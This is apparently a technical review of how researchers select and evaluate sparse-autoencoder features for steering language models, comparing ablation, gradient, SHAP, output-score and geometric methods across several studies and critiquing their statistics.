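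A sensible remedy is to shortlist features using gradients, then check them with ablation. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the test error on GPT-2, so a few exact measurements can correct much of a ranking. Ablating a shortlist of 200 features on 100 prompts takes 20,000 runs instead of 13 million. However, the shortlist can miss features whose effects the gradients badly underestimate.

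### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues selected SAE features by their estimated ablation effects and then tested the selection by removing features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and treated each feature and each SAE's reconstruction error as a node in the model's computation. They estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients and kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold. They estimated the connections between these nodes in a similar way to produce a sparse feature circuit.

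For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The counts are not strictly comparable because some of the nodes were reconstruction errors, each of which combines everything the SAE missed at that point.

Their main application, called SHIFT, removes an unwanted signal from a classifier. As in the SCR task, the classifier had learned from biographies of male professors and female nurses only. The procedure was as follows:

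1. Estimate the effect of zero-ablating each feature on the classifier's loss, and build a circuit from the features with the largest effects. This gave 67 features.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens that its ablation affects most, and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67.
3. Zero-ablate the rejected features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

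The table shows accuracy in percent on a balanced set of biographies. Accuracy for gender should be close to 50. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for profession among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
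| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 circuit features with the largest effects on gender removed | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The ablation estimates narrowed hundreds of thousands of features to few enough for people to inspect, but they could not separate wanted from unwanted features. On the biased data, features for "she" and for nursing both help the classifier, so both have large effects, and a person had to check what each feature meant. Choosing features by their effect on gender instead required balanced data, and it did as well as human selection on average but worse for the worst group.

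SHIFT is a favourable case for ablation scores because its edit is itself an ablation. The edit also changes a classifier's decision rather than the model's writing. The experiment gives no evidence about whether amplifying these 67 features, or the most influential of them, would work.

### SHAP and the effects of steering

Attribution methods can also explain a probe's output instead of the model's. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, by Xie and Al-Moubayed, tests whether the resulting scores predict what features do in the model. SHAP divides a predictor's output among its inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

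Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise positive film reviews from the 32,768 features of an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation, and the probe's weights. They then selected 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 percent of reviews. They steered with these features one at a time and measured the difference between the model's raw scores for "wonderful" and "awful".

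The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects of steering at the last token. The "size" column uses absolute values and the "direction" column uses signed values. Bold marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | **0.410** |
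| Neural network | SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Single gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | – |

For the neural network probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than they did with the steering effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The significant correlations are also fragile, since no single test remained significant after correction in a repeat with ten random sets of 20 features.

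The correlations for direction are probably near zero because of how the study averages its scores. For a linear probe, all three methods give a feature the score $w_i(z_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $z_i$ is its activation, and $\mu_i$ is its average activation in 100 background reviews. The study averages this score over 2,000 test reviews from the same collection, where the feature's average activation should be almost equal to $\mu_i$. The sign of the averaged score therefore depends mostly on sampling noise. The weight alone doesn't have this problem, and it predicted the direction of steering best.

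Scores for individual reviews avoid this averaging. Across 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each feature's score with the effect of ablating that feature in the same review. For the linear probe, the individual scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.41, compared with −0.27 for the averaged scores. Most of this advantage came from inactive features, whose ablation effect is exactly zero and whose individual scores are usually small. Among active features, the correlation was 0.20 for the individual scores and 0.29 for the averaged ones. The individual scores still predicted the direction of the effect better, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with −0.31.

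A further test used edits with a known result. When the researchers appended a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scores distinguished the features that had changed from random ones with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the deleted word's features are inactive in the edited sentence and so receive little attribution.

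These weak correlations are consistent with the near-perfect ones that Zhang and Wang found. Zhang and Wang took the gradient of the same output measure they used to check their estimates, whereas the SHAP scores explain a probe, and GPT-2 may not use a feature the way the probe does. The edits also differed, since one study pushed features by a fixed amount and the other removed their natural activations. If a researcher has access to the model's gradients, the gradient of the model's own output is a better choice than the SHAP scores.

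### What ablation misses

Zero-ablation can only score a feature on prompts where it is active, as the inactive features in the SHAP study illustrate. Someone who wants to make neutral text happier might test features on neutral prompts, where most features for happiness are inactive. These features would all score zero, however well they would steer. Attribution patching also gives them zero, even if the gradient is large, because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation.

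One remedy is to ablate on happy prompts. Another is to patch activations from a happy prompt into a neutral one. If the patch raises a feature from 0 to 15, it amplifies that feature, but only to a strength that occurs naturally.

Ablation also underrates features with substitutes, as in the example with the capped sum. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov and colleagues add that a model often holds the same information at several tokens. If an edit removes a behaviour at one position, the model may reconstruct it from another. In a preliminary check, ablating single features rarely changed behaviours already known to be tied to them.

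They therefore tested features of Gemma-3-4B by steering with each one in both directions, adding or subtracting twice its peak activation along its decoder direction at every token. Twelve prompts, two directions and three samples of each gave 72 texts per feature. A language model compared these with unsteered texts and described any consistent change. The 72 texts were split into six groups of 12, one for each combination of prompt type and steering direction. A feature passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups.

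Adding a feature and subtracting it need not have opposite effects, so testing both can reveal effects that testing only one would miss. Adding some features made stories more vivid, while subtracting them made the model step out of the story and speak as an AI assistant.

But a large enough push in almost any direction changes the text. When Danilov and colleagues ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, 72, 60 and 40 percent passed in the early, middle and late layers respectively. Of the random directions that passed, 69 to 85 percent had vague or inconsistent effects, compared with 21 to 26 percent for the selected features. None of the random directions made the model speak as an assistant. A steering test therefore needs random directions as a baseline, because strong steering tends to make unimportant directions look important. Ablation tends to err the other way and miss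 features that matter.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour on a given set of prompts, meaning that the behaviour weakens when the feature is removed. Amplification tests whether the feature is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour where it was absent. A feature can be sufficient but not necessary if it has a near-copy, or necessary but not sufficient if it works only alongside another feature.

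Circuit researchers use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, which requires the circuit to reproduce the behaviour with everything else ablated. No single steering feature could pass that test, because writing a happy sentence, for example, also takes grammar and vocabulary. Steering instead adds the feature to an otherwise intact model.

Necessity also needs a baseline, since removing almost anything does some damage. Li and Subramani compare ablating a circuit $S$ with ablating a random set $R$ of the same size and the same mix of component types:

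$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the model's accuracy after the ablation, and $\varnothing$ means that nothing is ablated. Across five models and six tasks, circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were usually necessary by this measure. But they were not specific, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more when relevance patching chose the components. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific.

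The same thing could happen with SAE features. A feature that keeps sentences grammatical may have a large ablation effect on sentiment, truthfulness and arithmetic, so it would rank highly for all three. Subtracting a feature's average effect on unrelated measures from its effect on the attribute would lower the rank of such features.

### The toy-model audit

An experiment on an artificial model with known features separates necessity from sufficiency most clearly. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal trained a small network to compress 32 input features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each input feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. Bal counted a match as correct if the absolute cosine similarity was at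 least 0.90.

Bal then tested each match in two ways. For ablation, the input contained only the target feature, and Bal set the matched SAE feature to zero. For steering, the target was absent, and Bal switched the matched SAE feature on with the correct sign. Specificity is the change in the target's output divided by the average change in all the other outputs. Bal compared a good SAE, which allows 4 active features per input, with a degraded one, which allows 13.

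| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input features matched | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched, but the SAE feature is never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

In the good SAE, the two matches that were never active had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The much higher rate in the abstract, 77 percent (17 of 22 closest matches), comes from an earlier run of the degraded SAE. Bal mentions only one of those 17 as reaching a similarity of 0.90.

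All five inactive matches have the same explanation. The small network had stored some pairs of input features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned one feature per line. SAE activations cannot be negative, so this feature activates for only one member of the pair. In one pair, ablating the feature had a specificity of 535 for that member and exactly zero for the other, but subtracting the feature's decoder direction produced the other member with a specificity of 310. Across the five pairs, steering specificity for the member that never activated the feature ranged from 143 to 310.

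An ablation ranking for the second member would put this feature at the bottom, although it steers extremely well with a negative coefficient. Running the test prompts through the encoder once beforehand would reveal the problem by showing which features are never active on them. An ablation score of zero for those features means only that the test could not measure their effect.

The effects were far less clean in a real model. Bal repeated the audit on one layer of GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Only 7 concepts had a match even at the looser limit of 0.5, and one of these matches was never active. Median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so a typical edit changed its target only about twice as much as the other concepts. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight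 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The low specificity could reflect poor matching as much as the features themselves, because there were only seven matches and each direction was estimated from few prompts.

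## Amplification effects and decoder geometry

Amplification can score features that are inactive on the test prompts, which ablation misses. The most direct test steers with the feature and grades the generated text, but this takes many model runs per feature. Another version uses less compute by amplifying the feature once, on one short prompt, and measuring the change in next-token probabilities.

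### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues proposed two scores based on the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to an internal vector to produce a list of tokens. For a decoder direction, the list contains the tokens that the direction would promote if the later layers did not change it. Here $L_i$ denotes the top 20 tokens of feature $i$.

The input score compares these tokens with the ones that activate the feature. From each of up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, take the token with the highest activation. If $T_i$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $L_i$:

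$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researcher runs the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raises the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. Let $t^*$ be the token in $L_i$ that the model then ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$. For a vocabulary $V$,

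$$P = \left(1-\frac{r(t^*)}{|V|}\right)p(t^*)$$

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The unsteered value is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one run per feature is enough. The rank term also has little effect, because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6 percent of its probability. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of the most likely token on the feature's list when the feature is steered strongly.

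Two examples show the difference between the scores. A layer 8 feature whose top tokens are forms of "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. On the prompt "She saw a", moderate steering never produced "primary", and very strong steering produced "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best steering strength, the model wrote about a girl with "her hair a mess", and at a higher strength it wrote only "hair".

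Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

Those few features tended to promote words that often accompany their top token. One feature with "contact" as its top token made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. It still had an output score of 0.215 because "lenses" is further down the same list of 20 tokens. The score compares a feature with its own tokens, so the researcher has to check separately that those tokens fit the attribute.

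In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent describe what activates each feature and what the feature promotes, then test both descriptions. Among features with two reliable descriptions, 70.7 percent promoted something different in meaning from what activated them. For example, one feature responds to cats but promotes "cute" and "lovely". Steering with this feature to make a model write about cats would produce affectionate language instead, however high the feature's output score.

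### How much dropping concepts explains

In their first test of the output score, Arad and colleagues counted how often 20-token continuations of neutral openings contained a token from $L_i$. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all sampled features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. Sampling only from later layers, without using the output score, raised the average to about 0.8, so depth accounts for roughly a third of the gain.

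They then filtered the features in AxBench on Gemma-2-9B:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so the filter can only drop a concept from the average, not replace a weak feature with a better one. Scores are never negative, so the average can rise from 0.293 over all concepts to 0.546 over the retained ones only if the strictest filter kept at most 54 percent of them. At layer 31 it kept at most 82 percent. Counting the dropped concepts as failures would bring both averages back to the unfiltered level or below. The filter did not improve steering for any single concept, so the whole gain over the unfiltered run comes from dropping concepts.

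The filter is still informative, since it identified in advance which concept-feature pairs would score well. But these pairs may have scored well because their features were good, their concepts were easy, or both. A concept like "hair" fits into many answers, and prompting might also score higher on it than on an abstract concept. Arad and colleagues compared their filtered averages with the other methods' averages over all concepts. Rescoring those methods on the retained concepts would help separate the two explanations. A more useful experiment would test several candidate features for every concept and use the output score to choose among them.

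The order of averaging may also explain why even the unfiltered scores were higher than those Wu and colleagues reported. Arad and colleagues average each of the three ratings over a concept's test responses and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first. If one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, AxBench scores both responses 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score, so it favours the rerun in any comparison with the published scores.

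### Δ Token Confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed an amplification score that needs no list of tokens. It measures how much a push changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. With the probabilities sorted so that $p_{(1)}$ is the largest,

$$C_k(p) = -\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{(j)}$$

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

Wang and colleagues set $k=1$, multiply the feature by 10 and use the single prompt "From my experience,". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the top probability before amplification to the top probability after it. A feature that raises the top probability from 0.3 to 0.9 scores −1.1, and one that lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 scores +1.1. They look for large changes in either direction, so these two features rank equally.

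The formula does not depend on which token is most likely. A feature that replaces "I" at 0.3 with "hair" at 0.3 scores zero even though the predicted token has changed, while one that only raises the probability of "I" scores well. Δ Token Confidence therefore measures how strongly a feature acts, and is even less related to a particular attribute than the output score is.

Wang and colleagues tested it with AxBench ratings on 30 SAEs for each of three models:

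| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The reported average improvement over the output score is 52.52 percent, but the gains in the table are 41, 37 and 13 percent, which average about 30. The higher figure may come from averaging the percentage gains for individual SAEs, which would give extra weight to SAEs with low scores.

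The selection procedure is a bigger problem. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of features, some with only one to five members, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. This raises the score even if the ranking is worthless. For example, if a tenth of the features score 1.5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.15. But ranking them at random and keeping the highest of the averages for the top one, two, three, four and five features gives an expected score of at least 0.30, about the value in the table for Δ Token Confidence. The output score was tested on sets of the same size, which favors Δ Token Confidence because the size was chosen to maximize its score. Choosing the set on one group of concepts and testing the rule on another would remove this advantage.

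### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues used the same 90 SAEs to test whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples of text that activate it, then use the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate it. An SAE's score is the average accuracy over 100 features.

Kendall's rank correlation between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Of two SAEs drawn at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative, though not significantly so, among those with 520 or more. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within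 one SAE are better to steer.

After selection by Δ Token Confidence, the correlation was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the most effective features. But this second correlation is with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but it gains 100 percent while the other gains 200 percent. If more interpretable SAEs tend to have higher scores before selection, this can push the correlation with percentage gain towards zero or below it. Wang and colleagues do not report the correlation between interpretability and the steering score after selection, which their conclusion needs.

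### When the test resembles the outcome

A one-token amplification test is a small version of the experiment whose result it predicts. In Arad and colleagues' first test, the two overlap almost completely, because the score and the outcome are both measured with the same kind of edit and the same 20 tokens. A feature that makes one of its tokens the most likely next word will usually produce that word within the next 20 tokens. The AxBench result is more independent of the score, because a grader rates whole answers against a written description of the concept.

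For someone who only wants to find good features, this resemblance is a strength, as it would be in any pilot experiment. The compute time matters, and so does whether another pilot that takes as long would predict better. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds per feature on one GPU. At that rate, testing a dictionary of 16,384 features takes 27 hours and one of 131,072 takes nine days, but testing a shortlist of 200 chosen by an observational score takes 20 minutes.

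A feature's output score and the number of times its word appears after steering are similar measurements, which is a problem when the result is used as evidence about why steering works. When both are high, they confirm that the edit has the same effect twice. They give no reason to think the model uses the feature to represent that word's concept on ordinary text.

Because a pilot uses only one strength, it can also fail where the main experiment would succeed, or succeed where it would fail. The output score uses a factor of 10, while the best factors for the effective features in Arad and colleagues' examples were between 1.6 and 6. At 10, a feature with a high output score may already make the model repeat a single word.

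### Behaviours without characteristic tokens

"Hair" has an obvious token list, but many attributes do not. When a model answers from a document instead of from memory, the words that show this differ with each question. No list of 20 tokens could represent this behaviour, and it could not appear on a neutral prompt without a document. Sentiment falls in between, because words such as "wonderful" are typical of positive sentences, but a sentence can be positive without them.

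Features for such behaviours can still steer the model. Liu and colleagues selected features using observational scores alone and raised success on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B from 41 percent without steering to between 58 and 60 percent. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), some features associated with personality traits were active at conjunctions, commas and full stops, which carry little information about personality on their own. Vectors built from the selected features could usually strengthen either side of a trait, depending on the sign of the coefficient. Neither study computed output scores, so the size of the gap is unknown, but a filter that required characteristic tokens could easily have discarded useful features in both.

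Δ Token Confidence can be computed for any feature, but it cannot tell a feature for faithfulness from one for punctuation. A more promising extension would keep the amplification and replace the token list with contrastive replies. For a knowledge conflict, the researcher would push the feature and measure the change in

$$\log P(\text{document's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

averaged over prompts that contain conflicting documents. This still takes only a few runs per feature and generates no text. It works less well for attributes such as tone, where thousands of replies are acceptable and the choice of two is arbitrary. For those, there may be no substitute for writing out the text and grading it.

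### Crowded directions and the cost of steering

Decoder directions are part of the SAE's weights, so a researcher can measure how close each one lies to its neighbours before running the model. If two directions have cosine similarity $c$, a push of $\alpha$ along the first also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the second. A feature with many close neighbours should therefore have a larger effect for the same coefficient, provided those neighbours push the text the same way.

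Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested this for one behaviour, how often a model declines a request. They define a feature's cost as the smallest coefficient that raises this rate by ten percentage points:

$$\alpha_i^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, i) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

Here $B$ is the rate over 100 prompts, and $\alpha$ takes eight nonzero values from 0.25 to 20. The two measures of crowding are the average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest directions and the similarity to the single nearest. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and $\log \alpha_i^*$ among features that reached the threshold. A negative value means more crowded features tended to need a smaller $\alpha$.

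| Model and layer | Features | 50 nearest | Single nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, wider SAE | 89 | −0.435 | −0.404 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 | −0.425 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 54 | −0.125 | −0.150 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 | −0.490 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
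| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 | about 0 |

The correlations are statistically significant except at layer 24 of the small Gemma model and in Qwen. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the crowding values among the features, 95 percent of the resulting Gemma correlations were weaker than about 0.17 to 0.23. Crowding also correlated more strongly with the cost than a small behavioural pilot did. On the wider SAE, the correlation was −0.435 for crowding and −0.339 for the change in behaviour at a coefficient of 1, where most features have little effect yet.

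However, a regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variance in $\log \alpha_i^*$ on new features, partly because most features in the small Gemma model had an $\alpha_i^*$ of exactly 2, 3 or 5. In Qwen, including the features that never reached the threshold made the correlation positive (0.28). Crowded features in that model were more likely to fail, which is the opposite of the expected pattern.

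Before ranking features by crowding, Khan and colleagues also kept only the 300 whose activation frequency differed most between relevant and neutral prompts, then removed any that barely changed the model's output when steered. Crowding was therefore used only to rank features that already had some connection with the behaviour, and it may be useless for finding such features in a full dictionary. A feature has the same crowding whether the goal is happiness or French, so crowding can at most break ties among candidates found by another score.

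In a further check on Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of all the selected features as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. This suggests that crowding helped because of what the neighbours represent rather than how many there are. If so, neighbours that represent something unrelated would add side effects without making the feature easier to steer.

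A related predictor, which does depend on the attribute, is a feature's similarity to a probe's direction. Liu and colleagues found that this similarity falls off roughly exponentially with a feature's rank, and that their four observational scores agree on the features with the highest similarity. They took this as a sign that similar features steer well. But the probe direction itself barely steered Gemma-2-2B on two of their three tasks, raising success from 41.1 to 42.4 percent on knowledge conflicts and from 62.5 to 63.5 percent on detoxification, far less than the SAE features did. It worked much better in Llama-2-7B, so how well similarity to a probe predicts steering may depend on the model.

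### Crowding and side effects

A low cost is not the same as a good result, since a feature that moves its neighbours can disturb behaviour that has nothing to do with the attribute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this disturbance for 300 features in each of four models, using ordinary encyclopedia text and no particular behaviour. Duan added each direction with a coefficient of 1 and measured two things. Stability is the consistency of the effect across contexts. If $\Delta\ell_x$ is the change in the model's raw token scores in context $x$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change, then

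$$S = \frac1N\sum_x \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_x, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. For the main comparison, Duan divides this count by the size of the change in token scores, so that a feature is not penalised simply for being strong.

In GPT-2 Small, crowding was the best single predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.466 with the undivided collateral count. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor of collateral was how strongly the direction directly promotes tokens, with correlations of 0.391 and 0.464 respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest correlation with any outcome was 0.350, between the length of the feature's encoder vector and a signed version of stability.

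The combined predictors outperformed both feature frequency and activation strength in every model. After Duan removed the part of stability explained by effect size, coefficient and natural activation, the remainder was still predictable in three models, but not clearly in Gemma. Duan applied this control only to stability, so the correlation between crowding and collateral in GPT-2 may partly reflect crowded features having larger effects of every kind.

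Duan then used the predictions to select features that had not been used in fitting and steered with them in new contexts. Each group had 25 to 32 features. Bold marks differences that were significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | **0.610** | **0.538** | **3.49** | **4.01** |
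| Pythia-70M | **0.879** | **0.803** | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | **0.433** | **0.450** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | **0.209** | **0.281** |

The reduction of about a quarter in Llama is the most useful of these results, and the groups there had effects of equal size. The collateral result for GPT-2 was not significant after the strictest correction. None of these numbers measures damage to the text. A later feature that changes by 0.05 may have no visible effect, and steering works through some of these changes. A coefficient of 1 is also weak steering, and in GPT-2 the collateral advantage shrank when Duan doubled the coefficient.

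Crowding may therefore make features easier to steer and increase the side effects for the same reason. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and Duan did not measure success at a target behaviour, so whether crowded features are better or worse to steer at the same level of success remains untested.

### Labels that fail under steering

Researchers often choose a feature by its label, which usually comes from the texts that activate it most, and confirm the label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this is not enough. In their grid, they vary the strength and compare the single feature with a set of features and with random directions.

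One feature in Gemma-2-2B was labeled as representing statements in which the model disclaims human feelings, with phrases such as "as an AI". Subtracting 200 units of its direction lowered the share of answers with such a disclaimer from 97 to 61 percent. It also raised the share in which the model speaks as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. The steered text was as varied as unsteered text. A similarly labeled feature in Qwen3-1.7B fit its label less well. Adding 500 units of its direction should have produced more disclaimers, but it reduced them from 87.5 to 34.4 percent and made the model write in a contemplative voice.

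The contradiction is strongest in Qwen, where the steered text is also worst. Only 12 of its 96 steered answers had normal variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered ones. The contradiction is milder in the Gemma case where the text stayed coherent. Subtracting a disclaimer feature removed disclaimers, as its label implies, but what replaced them could not be predicted from the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features by a rule fixed in advance and found no further coherent case. Because Qwen's text broke down at the strengths where its style changed, they give no estimate of how common such labels are.

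A standard detector of loops and very short answers flagged no problems in the Qwen text. Elsewhere, it flagged no failures even when vocabulary had shrunk to about a third of its normal variety. An amplification study that relies on such a detector can count repetitive text as successful steering.

How a single feature compares with a set of features depends heavily on whether their strengths are matched. Adding three Qwen features together put philosophical vocabulary into 89 percent of recipes and other practical answers, while adding one of them alone at the same coefficient put it into none. When that single feature was steered strongly enough to distort the activation about as much as the three together, the vocabulary appeared in 56 percent of the answers.

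In Qwen, subtracting the same three features sometimes produced answers with the outline of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of its contents. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 1 of 90 for a single feature and 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activation equally. Five other sets of three features, matched for length and similarity, never produced the pattern in 360 answers, though they often damaged the text in other ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the set and the single feature broke a similar share of practical answers when their strengths were matched (21 and 12.5 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals), and random directions broke none. Scoring features one at a time would therefore miss the combined effect in Qwen, while testing the set in Llama without matching strengths would have shown an apparent combined effect that came mostly from steering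 harder.

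## Why association with an attribute need not predict an intervention's effect

Editing a feature that responds reliably to an attribute can still have little effect on the output, or an unexpected one. Guo and colleagues argue that better observational scores cannot remove this risk, because the same recorded activations and outputs are compatible with many responses to an edit. They prove this for a broad class of responses, derive an exact formula for the error in a linear probe's prediction, and measure that error in four models.

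### What natural prompts leave open

Write $x$ for a prompt's activations at every token position after the first, $F(x)$ for a measure of the output, and $\Delta(x)$ for an edit. Guo and colleagues want to know the edit's average first-order effect, which attribution patching estimates:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

An observational score depends only on the activations and outputs of natural prompts. Suppose a researcher has recorded two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $v$ be a direction of length one at right angles to the difference between them. Now compare the model's true response $F$ with an altered one, where $t$ is any number:

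$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at $x_1$, because $x - x_1$ is zero there, and at $x_2$, because $v$ is perpendicular to $x_2 - x_1$. Both functions therefore give the same outputs on both prompts, and the same correlations, mean differences, mutual information estimates and probe weights. But pushing the activation by $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the output by an extra $\varepsilon t$ under $F_t$. Since $t$ can be any number, the outputs on the two prompts are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

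The same construction works with more prompts, for any direction orthogonal to all the differences between their activations. For $N$ prompts, these differences span at most $N-1$ dimensions. Unless the average edit lies within that span, no observational score determines the edit's effect.

The proof assumes that if $F$ is a possible response, then so is $F$ plus any linear function. Requiring the response to be smooth does not exclude the altered versions, because adding a linear function does not change the curvature. A researcher could exclude them all if they knew that the output responded only to directions in which the prompts already varied, but there is little reason to expect this of a language model.

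The assumption describes what recorded data can rule out. The model has one fixed response, and anyone with its weights can compute the gradient. At each recorded prompt, the gradients of $F$ and $F_t$ differ by $tv$, so a backward pass distinguishes the two functions even though their outputs on those prompts are identical.

Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length. No group in their evaluation data had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9 percent of a steering edit's length lay outside that span. A larger sample would cover more directions, but steering edits would still be hard to cover because each changes only one token position, while natural prompts usually differ at several.

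Despite this result, an observational score may well correlate with steering effects across the features of a particular model. But the data used to compute the score cannot establish that correlation, so checking for it requires intervening or computing gradients.

### A probe's prediction and its three errors

A score such as mutual information ranks features without predicting how much an edit will change the output. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe for each feature that predicts the output from the component of the final token's activation along the feature's decoder direction. If the probe's slope is $\beta$ and an edit raises that component by $u$ on average, the probe predicts a change of $\rho = \beta u$. For a given feature, rescaling a correlation or a difference in class means also gives $\beta$, so the analysis extends to those scores.

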